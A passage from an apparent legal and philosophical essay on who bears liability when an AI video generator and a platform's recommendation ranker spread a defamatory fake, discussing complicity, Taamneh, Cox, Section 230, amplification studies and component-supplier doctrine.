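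Now suppose that nobody has warned the developer, but its advertisements invite people to take revenge on teachers they hated at school. On all the accounts, the developer is blameworthy, even though it has never heard of this teacher. However, encouragement has to reach the person who commits the wrong. In Kutz's example, someone who shouts "shoot him!" at a deaf person is not an accomplice to the shooting. If the user never saw the advertisements, the developer did not encourage this clip, but it still supplied the tool intending users to misuse it.

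The operator of the ranker learns more from a complaint than the developer does from a warning about an account, because the complaint identifies a finished clip and gives a reason to think it false. Gardner's account handles this well because it allows that failing to prevent a wrong can be complicity. Usually other people, especially the wrongdoer, are better placed to prevent the wrong, but once the clip is on the platform, the operator can stop its spread there more easily than anyone else.

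The timing limits the operator's responsibility, as it did Larkin's. If 60,000 of the 100,000 viewers had already seen the clip when the teacher complained, the operator can be complicit only in the harm the other 40,000 views added. If the school had already dismissed her by then, that harm may be a small part of her loss.

A product's design can also change the kind of contribution. Grok's own account posted the altered photographs, so the company has arguably done the wrong itself. If so, it doesn't matter whether it also helped the people who asked for them.

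### Recommendation systems and terrorism

American courts also distinguish taking part in a wrong from merely being useful to the wrongdoer. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State (ISIS) killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, recommended its posts to likely sympathisers and removed too few of those posts.

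Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a householder. The burglar's partner, who had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods, was held liable for the death although she had not known about that burglary. The Supreme Court read the case as requiring conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so the less help a defendant gave, the guiltier their state of mind must have been.

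All nine justices agreed that the family's claim failed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack. The companies' recommendation systems matched any content with any user likely to view it, and the Court called them "agnostic" about the content. The family's remaining complaint was that the companies had not done enough to remove ISIS, but it could identify no duty to do so. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the platforms to phone companies, which would not normally be accused of aiding a drug deal even if, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes him, "conference-call or video-call features made the sale easier". His reason for limiting liability, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), was that otherwise "ordinary merchants could become liable for any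 misuse of their goods".

The comparison with a phone company is open to doubt, because a phone company doesn't suggest whom to call. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the Court for treating recommendation as passive. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also wrote separately that different allegations and a different record might lead to different conclusions, according to Howe on the Court's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023).

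The teacher's complaint to the platform about the clip would give her a stronger case than Alassaf's family had. The family struggled to connect ISIS videos in general to one attack in Istanbul, whereas the clip itself injures the teacher. She would still have to show that the platform meant to help, not just that it was slow or indifferent. *Taamneh* counts against her if her evidence is that the ranker treated the clip like every other popular post. It would be less of an obstacle if an employee had read her complaint, seen that the clip was fake and left it in the recommendations because it was popular.

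### File-sharing and the rule on intent

The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter and clearer rule for copyright law in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to copy music illegally. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for illegal copying in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the copying identified. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

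On 25 March 2026 the Court held that Cox was not liable. Contributory infringement, or liability for someone else's copying, requires that a company intended people to use its service to infringe. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show that the company induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the copying and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) is an example of inducement. Two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses but that people used mostly to copy music and films. The companies advertised it to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing material, and earned more as use increased. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find them liable because they had promoted the software as a tool for infringement, and that the missing filter alone would not have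 been enough.

The tailoring test comes from a 1984 case about the Betamax video recorder. The Court refused to hold its maker liable because people could also use it lawfully, for instance to record a television programme and watch it later. Most video generators would pass this test easily, because people make many harmless clips with them. An app that only undresses people in photographs might fail it, if the test applied to that kind of harm.

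The Grok case would be harder to treat as inducement than it may seem. Musk's bikini picture advertised what Grok could do, but because it showed Musk himself, it is weak evidence that xAI wanted people to undress strangers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two routes. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, can count as intending to help with the shooting. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet provider could sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who admits that a rival provider cut him off for years of piracy.

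She still thought that Cox lacked the necessary knowledge, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used. She compared the case with *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The companies knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers knew which ones.

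A hosted generator's developer has much better information than Cox or a gun maker because it can see the account, the prompt and the finished clip. Under Sotomayor's approach, a developer that continues to serve an account after learning that it is misusing the generator might be liable, while one that knows only that some users are malicious would not. Under the majority's test, knowing about the account would make no difference unless the developer had induced the misuse or tailored its service to it.

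### Beyond copyright

*Cox* does not directly govern the teacher's claim. The Court was interpreting the Copyright Act, which doesn't mention liability for other people's infringement, and it was unwilling to extend such liability beyond its own precedents. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, points out that the two routes come from patent law, where they are written into the statute. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the majority seems to have dropped a test that appeal courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Those are changes within copyright law, whereas a state court hearing a claim for defamation, or for deliberately causing emotional distress, applies its own state's law on who counts as helping.

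*Taamneh* is likely to influence such a court more. It also interpreted a statute, but it did so by examining the general law of aiding and abetting, which state courts share. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people are liable if they know that someone else's conduct is wrongful and give substantial help. A state judge could follow that wording and hold a warned developer liable, or could follow *Taamneh* and require something closer to wanting the wrong to succeed.

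*The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, mentions possible consequences for generative AI services. These will be largest in copyright disputes over what users make with a generator. Even in those disputes, *Cox* does not settle whether a company whose own system produces the copy has infringed directly, because the case concerned a company that only carried other people's copies.

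### Careless companies that profit from abuse

The most serious objection to this view is that it excuses companies that know about abuse in general and make money from it but take care never to intend it. According to Sony, Cox's employees said they were reluctant to act on the notices because they wanted to protect subscription income, yet the labels won nothing. Under a strict rule of purpose, a developer could likewise keep its advertisements respectable, leave its filter weak and collect fees from abusive users without being an accomplice.

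A defender of the view can reply that complicity is only one ground of liability, and that a company that did not join in the user's wrong may still have been negligent. *Taamneh* and *Cox* were about helping with someone else's wrong, and neither decided when a company is liable for its own carelessness. Keeping the two grounds separate also means that a weak filter alone does not make a company an accomplice to every fake that gets through.

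The amount a developer owes can depend on which of the two grounds applies. On the invented figures, a careless developer owes at most $90,000. An accomplice is responsible for the wrong itself, so a developer that deliberately helped could owe the full $100,000, including the $10,000 of harm that the user and the ranker could have caused without its help. That developer would also find it much harder to argue that another company would have made the clip.

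The strength of this reply depends on whether the injured party can actually sue for negligence. Record labels can't sue an internet provider for negligence over other people's copying, so *Cox* closed the only route they had left in that case. The teacher can in principle, but negligence law gives little protection for lost earnings and reputation, and Section 230 may block her claim against the platform. If she can't sue for negligence, a rule that strictly requires purpose leaves her with a claim only against the user. That is a good reason for courts to prefer Lepora and Goodin's threshold of knowledge once a company has received a credible warning about a particular account or clip. The company can then stop helping one person without withdrawing its product from anyone else, so the fear of making ordinary merchants liable is a weak objection.

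## Whether ranking is an act of its own, and how much harm it adds

Up to $80,000 of the teacher's loss depended on the ranker. To recover any of it from an American platform, she must persuade a court that the platform is liable for its ranking as well as for carrying the user's post, then show how much the ranking added to her loss. Judges disagree about whether platforms are liable for ranking, and their rulings on that question have mostly ended lawsuits before anyone measured the added harm.

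### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libelous post, because Prodigy screened some posts and so counted as a publisher. That gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A separate clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

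Most of the difficulty comes from the word "publisher". At common law, a newspaper that prints a libel is liable much as the writer is, while a bookshop, which lawyers call a distributor, is liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court decided that Section 230 protects online services in both roles, and most other courts followed. The teacher's report to the platform therefore has little legal effect in most of the United States, because a platform that knows the clip is fake has the same protection as one that doesn't.

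Courts usually apply a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Section 230 bars a claim if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. Social media platforms meet the first requirement, so the cases on ranking are about the other two.

### Courts that treat ranking as publishing

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to people likely to support the group. The federal appeals court in New York held that matching posts with readers' interests is part of publishing them. Publishers have always had to decide what to show and where, and the court saw no reason for Facebook to lose its protection because it used software to do this.

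In 2015, a white supremacist murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), one victim's daughter alleged that Facebook's ranker had radicalised the killer. Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected her claim and compared Facebook's sorting of posts to an editor's choice of stories for the front page.

A newspaper that puts a libel on its front page is liable at common law for its own act. If ranking is like editing, then it is also the platform's own act, and the platform escapes liability only because Congress chose to protect online services from liability for such acts. The rulings that make this comparison therefore give little support to the idea that a ranker merely carries posts, and they have little weight in a country without a similar statute.

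The Appellate Division, Fourth Department followed both decisions when it dismissed the Buffalo families' claims in 2025. It thought the families could not plausibly claim that the gunman would have killed anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. Because the harm depended on what the posts contained, the majority saw the claim as one about publishing them, whatever the families called it. By the same reasoning, the teacher's claim is about the clip, since spreading a video of her garden would not have harmed her. But her loss required both the clip and its wide circulation, so the ranking could have been necessary as well as the content.

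In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), by contrast, parents sued over the same Snapchat speed display as in the *Maynard* case, alleging that it tempted young drivers to go too fast. Section 230 did not bar that claim, because Snap had made the feature itself and the danger didn't come from anybody's post. Two dissenters in the Appellate Division thought the Buffalo claims were similar. They pointed to endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and overnight notifications, all of which could keep a teenager on a platform whatever he was watching. The teacher can't use that argument, because her harm didn't come from how long anyone spent scrolling.

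### The view that ranking is the platform's own speech

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page, its feed of recommended videos, showed her a clip of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves on camera. She tried it and died. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit in 2022. According to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*, he thought Congress, not the courts, should consider whether immunity from such suits was wise.

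In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, revived most of the case. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court had reasoned that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it applies its own standards to decide what its feeds show. The Third Circuit concluded that a recommendation is the platform's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only other people's information, does not protect it. The judges suggested they might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video with the search box, because TikTok would then have looked more like a store of other people's videos than a promoter of them.

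A recommendation could be expressive and still count as another's information. The editor of a poetry anthology expresses something by choosing the poems, but the poets still wrote them. At most, a recommendation conveys that the viewer may want to watch the clip, which is not a lie about the teacher. The strongest version of the argument in *Anderson* rests on conduct rather than speech. TikTok chose to show that video to a child who had not asked for it, and her mother sued over that choice.

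Judge Paul Matey agreed in a separate opinion that the case should continue, but for a narrower reason. He wanted to restore the old distinction between publishers and distributors, under which Section 230 protects a platform for hosting a video but not for continuing to distribute it once it knows about the danger. On his reading, Anderson's mother could sue TikTok for hosting and recommending videos that it knew were killing children, but not merely because the videos were on the platform. The difference from the majority matters a good deal to the teacher because her best evidence is that she complained.

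| What the teacher complains of | *Force* and *M.P.* | *Anderson* majority | Judge Matey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform hosted the clip before she complained | Barred | Probably barred | Barred |
| The ranker recommended it before she complained | Barred | Allowed | Barred unless the platform already knew |
| The ranker kept recommending it afterwards | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| The clip stayed on the user's page afterwards | Barred | Probably barred | Allowed |

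"Allowed" here means only that Section 230 would not stop the claim. She would still have to prove fault, causation and the other elements of her claim. Matey's approach fits the moral intuitions in this case best, because a platform resembles the bookshop until it learns from her complaint what is in the clip. The risk is that platforms would delete anything that attracts a complaint, including true reports that embarrass powerful people.

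### Heads I win, tails you lose

The majority in the 2025 Buffalo ruling also answered *Anderson* by arguing that Section 230 protects ranking if it is publishing, and the First Amendment protects it if it is the platform's own speech. The majority called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in favour of the platforms and said that at least one of the two always protects them.

That conclusion is too broad, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech from lawsuits. The majority's answer was strong in the Buffalo case because the families had conceded that the racist posts were constitutionally protected. But a false video of a named teacher committing a crime can be defamatory, and newspapers lose libel cases even though what they publish is their own speech. The majority itself warned that *Anderson* would make platforms with rankers liable for every defamatory statement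 that users post. *Anderson* could not have that effect if the First Amendment protected ranking regardless of the content being ranked.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court also did not consider feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying any of the platform's own standards. The Buffalo majority avoided this question by reading the complaints as alleging that the companies chose material to keep the gunman engaged. A platform weakens its claim to be expressing anything when it describes its ranker as neutrally reflecting what people like, as the companies successfully did in *Taamneh*.

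### Judges who follow the rule and dislike it

In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two Rohingya women sued over anti-Rohingya violence in Myanmar, arguing that Facebook's ranker encouraged users to write hateful posts as well as spreading them. The court gave the example of a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy post gets more angry comments, so the ranker shows it to more people, who add comments of their own, and the user learns to post more conspiracies and fewer recipes.

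The judges held that Section 230 barred the claims under their court's precedents, because matching users with posts is publishing even when the users haven't asked for them. They also found that Meta had not helped to develop the unlawful content, because the complaint did not allege that the ranker treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular posts, and nothing in Facebook's design had made those posts unlawful.

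All three judges then wrote or joined opinions arguing that those precedents go too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publisher" to traditional decisions such as whether to print, withdraw or alter something, which would exclude recommendations. She cited a dating app that kept its protection even though it had matched a child with adult men, and she agreed with *Anderson*. Judge Ryan Nelson would return to the old line between publishers and distributors, an approach close to Matey's. The Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* points out that Nelson would protect some algorithms that Berzon would not. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* objects that a distinction from centuries of printing fits modern online publishing poorly.

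The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). On 3 November, the Ninth Circuit relied on the same precedents in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a non-precedential decision. It held that a sex-trafficking victim could not avoid Section 230 by basing her claim on Instagram's recommendations instead of the posts.

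A footnote in the Rohingya ruling suggests a narrower claim for the teacher. In 2025 the same court had held, in a case against Twitter, that Section 230 does not bar a claim about how a platform lets people report abuse, if the duty doesn't treat the platform as a publisher. The Rohingya women had complained that people could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. They lost the point because they didn't defend it in their reply brief. If the teacher's platform had a reporting form that didn't work, she might sue over the form. If the form worked and an employee ignored her report, Section 230 would probably bar the claim, although the conduct is worse.

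In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed the claims against the companies with rankers on causation, so it neither approved nor rejected the Appellate Division's view of ranking. The three dissenters would have let those claims continue, which was possible only if Section 230 did not bar them at that stage. Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the case, was openly unsure. As Goldman quotes her, the state's existing test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", "does little to answer" whether the conduct of modern platforms counts as such a function.

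The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had offered the court a compromise. A platform would keep its protection for recommendations unless it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful, by doing more than amplifying it. Platforms would still be responsible for harmful design and engineering decisions that are separable from publishing. The compromise would not help the teacher, because her complaint is about amplification.

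### When the platform's own generator made the content

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider under the statute, and New York's highest court recognised in 2011 that one item can have several providers. A company whose generator draws a picture seems to be responsible for at least part of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, remarking that AI writing poetry goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content.

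The company's best reply is that a generator is a neutral tool. Courts have protected websites that supply an empty text box, even when users fill it with something illegal, and a generator's user also decides what to ask for. But a text box adds nothing to what people type, and courts ask whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The answer differs between the two main cases. When a user asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the generator supplies the image of her body, which is what makes the picture unlawful. In the teacher's case, the user supplied the lie and the generator made it convincing. A developer could argue that only the lie is defamatory, but this would not cover any false details the generator invented.

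If the generator's output does not count as another's content, the ranker that spreads it may also lose its protection, but only if the same company is responsible for both. X's position on Grok's pictures is therefore weak. Its lawyers could still argue that one subsidiary runs the platform and a separate one built Grok, so each is "another" provider to the other. A court might accept that argument for two firms that really operate apart, but it is harder to accept when the platform's own account posts the picture.

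None of this helps the teacher's case against the platform. The user and the generator's developer are both third parties to the platform, so the clip is someone else's information no matter how much of it the generator made.

### How to measure amplification

Courts decided *Force*, *M.P.*, *Anderson*, the Rohingya case and the Buffalo appeals on the complaints alone, before the plaintiffs could demand internal records. The 2025 Buffalo majority thought early dismissal was essential because years of litigation would defeat the purpose of Section 230 even if the companies eventually won. But according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the federal appeals court for the western states has since held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, so Meta could not appeal before trial in the litigation over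 social media addiction. More cases may now reach the stage where plaintiffs can obtain evidence.

A ranker typically predicts how each reader will react to a post, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results. The code that Twitter published in spring 2023 weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 13.5 and a report of abuse at −369, among other terms. Suppose the software predicts that a reader has a 1 per cent chance of liking the teacher's clip, 2 per cent of reposting it, 4 per cent of replying and 0.05 per cent of reporting it. On those four terms the clip scores about 0.38. A friend's holiday photograph with a 10 per cent chance of a like, 0.5 per cent of a repost and 1 per cent of a reply scores 0.19, so the clip ranks above it. If the predicted chance of a report rose to 0.15 per cent, the clip's score would fall almost to zero. Employees chose the weights,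 though none of them has to see the clip for it to be ranked this way.

To say how much such a ranker adds, a researcher first has to choose another feed for comparison. For a single post, the usual measure is

amplification = (views with the ranker ÷ views with the comparison feed) − 1

and the share of views that the ranker added is

1 − (views with the comparison feed ÷ views with the ranker).

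If the teacher's clip would have reached 5,000 followers without any ranking or resharing, its 100,000 views amount to amplification of 1,900 per cent, and the ranker added 95 per cent of them. If it would have reached 40,000 people through a feed in time order with resharing, amplification is 150 per cent and the ranker added 60 per cent. One natural baseline is the feed that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer, which does not rely on profiling the user. For a negligence claim, the better baseline is the same ranker run with reasonable care, for example one that stops recommending a clip while somebody checks a credible complaint.

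The researcher then has to find out what would have happened under the other feed. Platforms can randomly assign users to the ranked feed or the comparison feed and count what each group sees. They can also withhold randomly chosen posts from recommendations. Either way, chance decides the groups, so a large difference between them is probably due to the ranker.

Experiments that randomly assign users to a ranked or time-ordered feed can understate what the ranker adds. Someone in the time-ordered group may see a clip only because a person in the ranked group saw it first and reshared it, so the time-ordered group sees more such clips than it would if the whole platform ran in time order.

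### What the experiments found

The largest published experiment came from Twitter. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared how far politicians' posts travelled among users with a ranked feed and among a control group of nearly two million accounts that the company had kept on a time-ordered feed since 2016. In Canada, ranking amplified posts from Liberal politicians by 43 per cent and those from Conservatives by 167 per cent. By the formula above, it accounted for about 30 per cent of the Liberals' views and 63 per cent of the Conservatives'. Amplification varied widely among individual politicians within a party.

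Outside researchers can't assign feeds to millions of people, so for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each participant. In February 2023, about 800 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their ranked feed and the first ten they would have seen in time order from accounts they followed. The participants answered questions about both sets. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the ranker chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent in time order, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, against 38 per cent. The participants did not prefer the political posts the ranker chose.

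The design measures what a ranker selects but not how many people see a given post, and it covers only the top of the feed. The difference is also moderate. Even in the time-ordered feed, just over half of the political posts from accounts people followed expressed anger.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Without the platform's help, the researchers reordered posts through a browser extension. It used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, then moved those posts up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about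 two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a shift of this size equals roughly three years of change in the country as a whole.

That is good evidence that order alone can affect people, because the posts came from their ordinary feeds and the participants whose posts were rearranged were chosen at random. The experiment didn't measure how much effect X's own ranker had, since no participant saw a feed without it. It also measured the effect on readers, whereas the teacher's injury depends on what a few people around her did after seeing one clip.

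A ranked feed isn't always more harmful than a time-ordered one. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram and randomly moved some of them to a time-ordered feed for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* reports that these users saw more material from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the ordinary ranked feed, though less uncivil material on Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had changed its ranker during the study with emergency measures against misinformation, which would make the ordinary ranker look better than it was. A platform could still use the study to argue that a fake might have spread further without ranking.

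Another problem with time-ordered feeds is that they can still reflect a ranker's influence on whom people follow. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users of X to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on several questions, but people who moved away from it did not shift the other way. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards.

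Evidence on synthetic images is much thinner. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 such images. They found that Facebook recommended some of the images to people who did not follow the pages, but without a comparison feed nobody can say how large an effect the ranking had.

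The most useful experiment on abusive images concerns complaints. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as nudity without consent. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within about a day and none of the others in three weeks. This bears on what a platform could have done after a victim's report, since X could evidently act within a day. Neither the experiment nor the counts of Grok's pictures measure ranking.

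### From an average to one post

Courts already have to apply averages to individuals in drug cases. If a drug more than doubles the rate of a disease, some American judges accept that it more likely than not caused a given patient's disease. By the same arithmetic, a ranker that amplifies a kind of post by more than 100 per cent would have added more than half the views of such posts, so a view picked at random would more likely than not be due to the ranker.

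The analogy is risky, because posts vary far more than doses of a drug. Most posts get almost no views and a few get millions, so the average for a category may describe hardly any post in it. An average can also hide what a ranker does to particular people. Suppose a ranker replaces every angry post in a feed with a different angry post. The proportion of angry posts would stay the same, so a study like that of Milli and colleagues would find no effect, but the ranker would have decided entirely whom the angry posts were about. For the teacher, what matters is that the ranker chose this clip over others.

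The platform could learn much more from its own records. If it keeps a small random group of users on a time-ordered feed, as Twitter did, it can check how many of them saw this particular clip. If the group is 1 per cent of ten million users and 400 of them saw it, that would suggest that about 40,000 people would have seen the clip if everyone had a time-ordered feed, give or take roughly 10 per cent from chance. The true number without ranking is probably lower, because users with ranked feeds reshare the clip to users in the group. If only four people in the group saw it, the estimate would be too rough to be much use.

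Even 400 views may provide little evidence about the audience that led to her losing the job. If 1,500 parents at the school use the platform, only about 15 of them would be in the time-ordered group. Her lawyer would need the record of each relevant view, including when it took place, whether the viewer followed the user, and whether the clip came up as a recommendation, in a feed of followed accounts, through a search or through a link. Engineers could also rerun the ranker on the posts available to a particular parent at that moment, with the clip demoted. That would show whether the parent would have seen it then, but not whether a friend would have sent it the next day.

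Platforms don't keep such records for ever, so a victim's lawyer has to ask early for them to be preserved. The request has to cover more than the head teacher's account. If a parent found the clip among the recommendations and sent the school a link, the head's records would show only the link, even though the ranker had recommended the clip to the parent.

### A separable contribution or mere carriage

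The view count shows that the platform delivered the clip to 100,000 people, but not how many would have seen it without the ranking. A study showing that the ranker favours angry posts in general is some evidence that ranking added to the spread, but this clip might have spread anyway. If most viewers followed the user, searched for the teacher's name or opened a link from a friend, the platform acted much like a host, and a court should hesitate to hold it responsible for the spread even where no statute protects it.

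The case that ranking contributed separately to the harm is much stronger if the clip was recommended to people with no connection to the user, if few people in a comparison group with time-ordered feeds saw it, and if the recommendations continued after the teacher complained. Evidence that a safer setting was available would show fault as well as causation. The case does not require proof that the ranker singled out the teacher or that anyone at the company disliked her.

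The ranker's share of the harm can differ from its share of the views. Suppose the school dismissed the teacher after three parents complained. If all three followed the user and would have seen the clip in any feed, the ranker did not cause the dismissal, even if it added 60,000 views and made her humiliation worse. But if all three saw the clip only because the ranker recommended it, and the school would not have acted without their complaints, the ranker was a factual cause of the dismissal, even if it added no other views.

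## What follows for developers who supply one component

The platform has records that could show how the teacher's clip spread, and the company whose generator made the clip has the prompt and the account that sent it. Neither can see the other's records. Each is a component developer, a firm that builds one part of a composed AI system and does not control the rest. Such a firm's duties depend partly on how much it can find out and prevent.

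### What each firm can see

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI services as the joint product of several firms linked by flows of data. A firm generally knows its own suppliers and customers but little about anyone further along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A school that buys a homework app may not know which company trained the underlying model, and that company may not know that schoolchildren use it.

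*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party knows about the risks. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how other people will use it. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job often have less technical skill, although they choose the setting where it can do harm. Users understand their own purposes but may not know where the system tends to fail. Suppliers may not know about a risk or may keep it secret for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when the parts work together. The teacher's loss is an example of the last kind, since $75,000 of it would not have happened without both companies' systems and the user.

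Reed and colleagues want regulators' rules to cover suppliers, but they would leave the main responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the system. Microsoft, which sells AI services to other firms, funded the research, but a supplier would be unlikely to choose that conclusion.

Outsiders see even less of the supply chain than the firms do. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for documents about 36 large model developers and used a language model to pick out the business relationships mentioned in them. From more than 13,000 documents they built a network of about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after removing those that rarely appear. The network is densest around the big developers and leaves out private deals, so a victim probably couldn't use it to find out whose generator powers an obscure app.

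Dividing the work also affects what engineers think they should worry about. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer. They treated AI systems as assemblies of separate modules and expected the previous or next person in the chain to deal with possible harms. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but the attitude does explain how an obvious danger can go unaddressed even when everyone in the chain is conscientious.

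Some of a developer's ignorance is also a choice. A generator's developer can ask a business customer what its app is for, try the app, and decide how long to keep prompts. But it can't track every clip online, at least not at a reasonable cost. It also can't always tell a malicious clip from satire, because the prompts for both may be identical.

### The component-parts doctrine

In American product liability law, Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. The seller is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise the seller is not liable, even if it knew what the buyer was building.

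In the 1980s the Texas company Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon that it bought from DuPont. Many of the implants broke up inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996). Teflon had many safe uses, Vitek had designed the implants, and DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make the material for medical use. If DuPont had been liable, it would have needed its own experts on jaw implants and every other product that contains Teflon. Some suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers because of the threat of such lawsuits, and in 1998 Congress passed a statute to protect suppliers.

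Under the *Restatement*, a supplier participates substantially if it helps to redesign the finished product around its component, or plays a large role in choosing the component for the buyer. Making a component to the buyer's specifications or giving ordinary technical advice is not enough.

Many AI developers sell other firms access to a generator through an interface. A firm's app sends each user's prompt to the developer's servers and gets back a picture or video. The app's maker is the integrator, the firm that joins components into a product people use. If the teacher's enemy had made the clip with such an app, the developer would say that it sold a general-purpose part, much as DuPont did.

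The teacher could reply that the generator itself was defective, because one that makes a convincing crime video of any named person on request is dangerous in any app. Under the common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, and she could point to rival generators with filters. The developer would be in a much stronger position if it had supplied a working filter and the app's maker had switched it off.

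If the component was sound, the teacher would have to show that the developer substantially helped integrate it into the app. Selling standard access with published instructions would probably not count, but training a special version for the app or turning off a filter at the app maker's request might. The rule fits hosted generators badly because the main reason for it, that component makers can't monitor other people's products, is much weaker for them. DuPont could not inspect the implants that Vitek made, whereas a developer that hosts its generator receives every prompt and makes every picture.

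One court has applied the doctrine to an AI model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company and Google. A federal judge in Florida let the claim against Google as a component maker proceed, because the mother had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, a point on which American courts still disagree.

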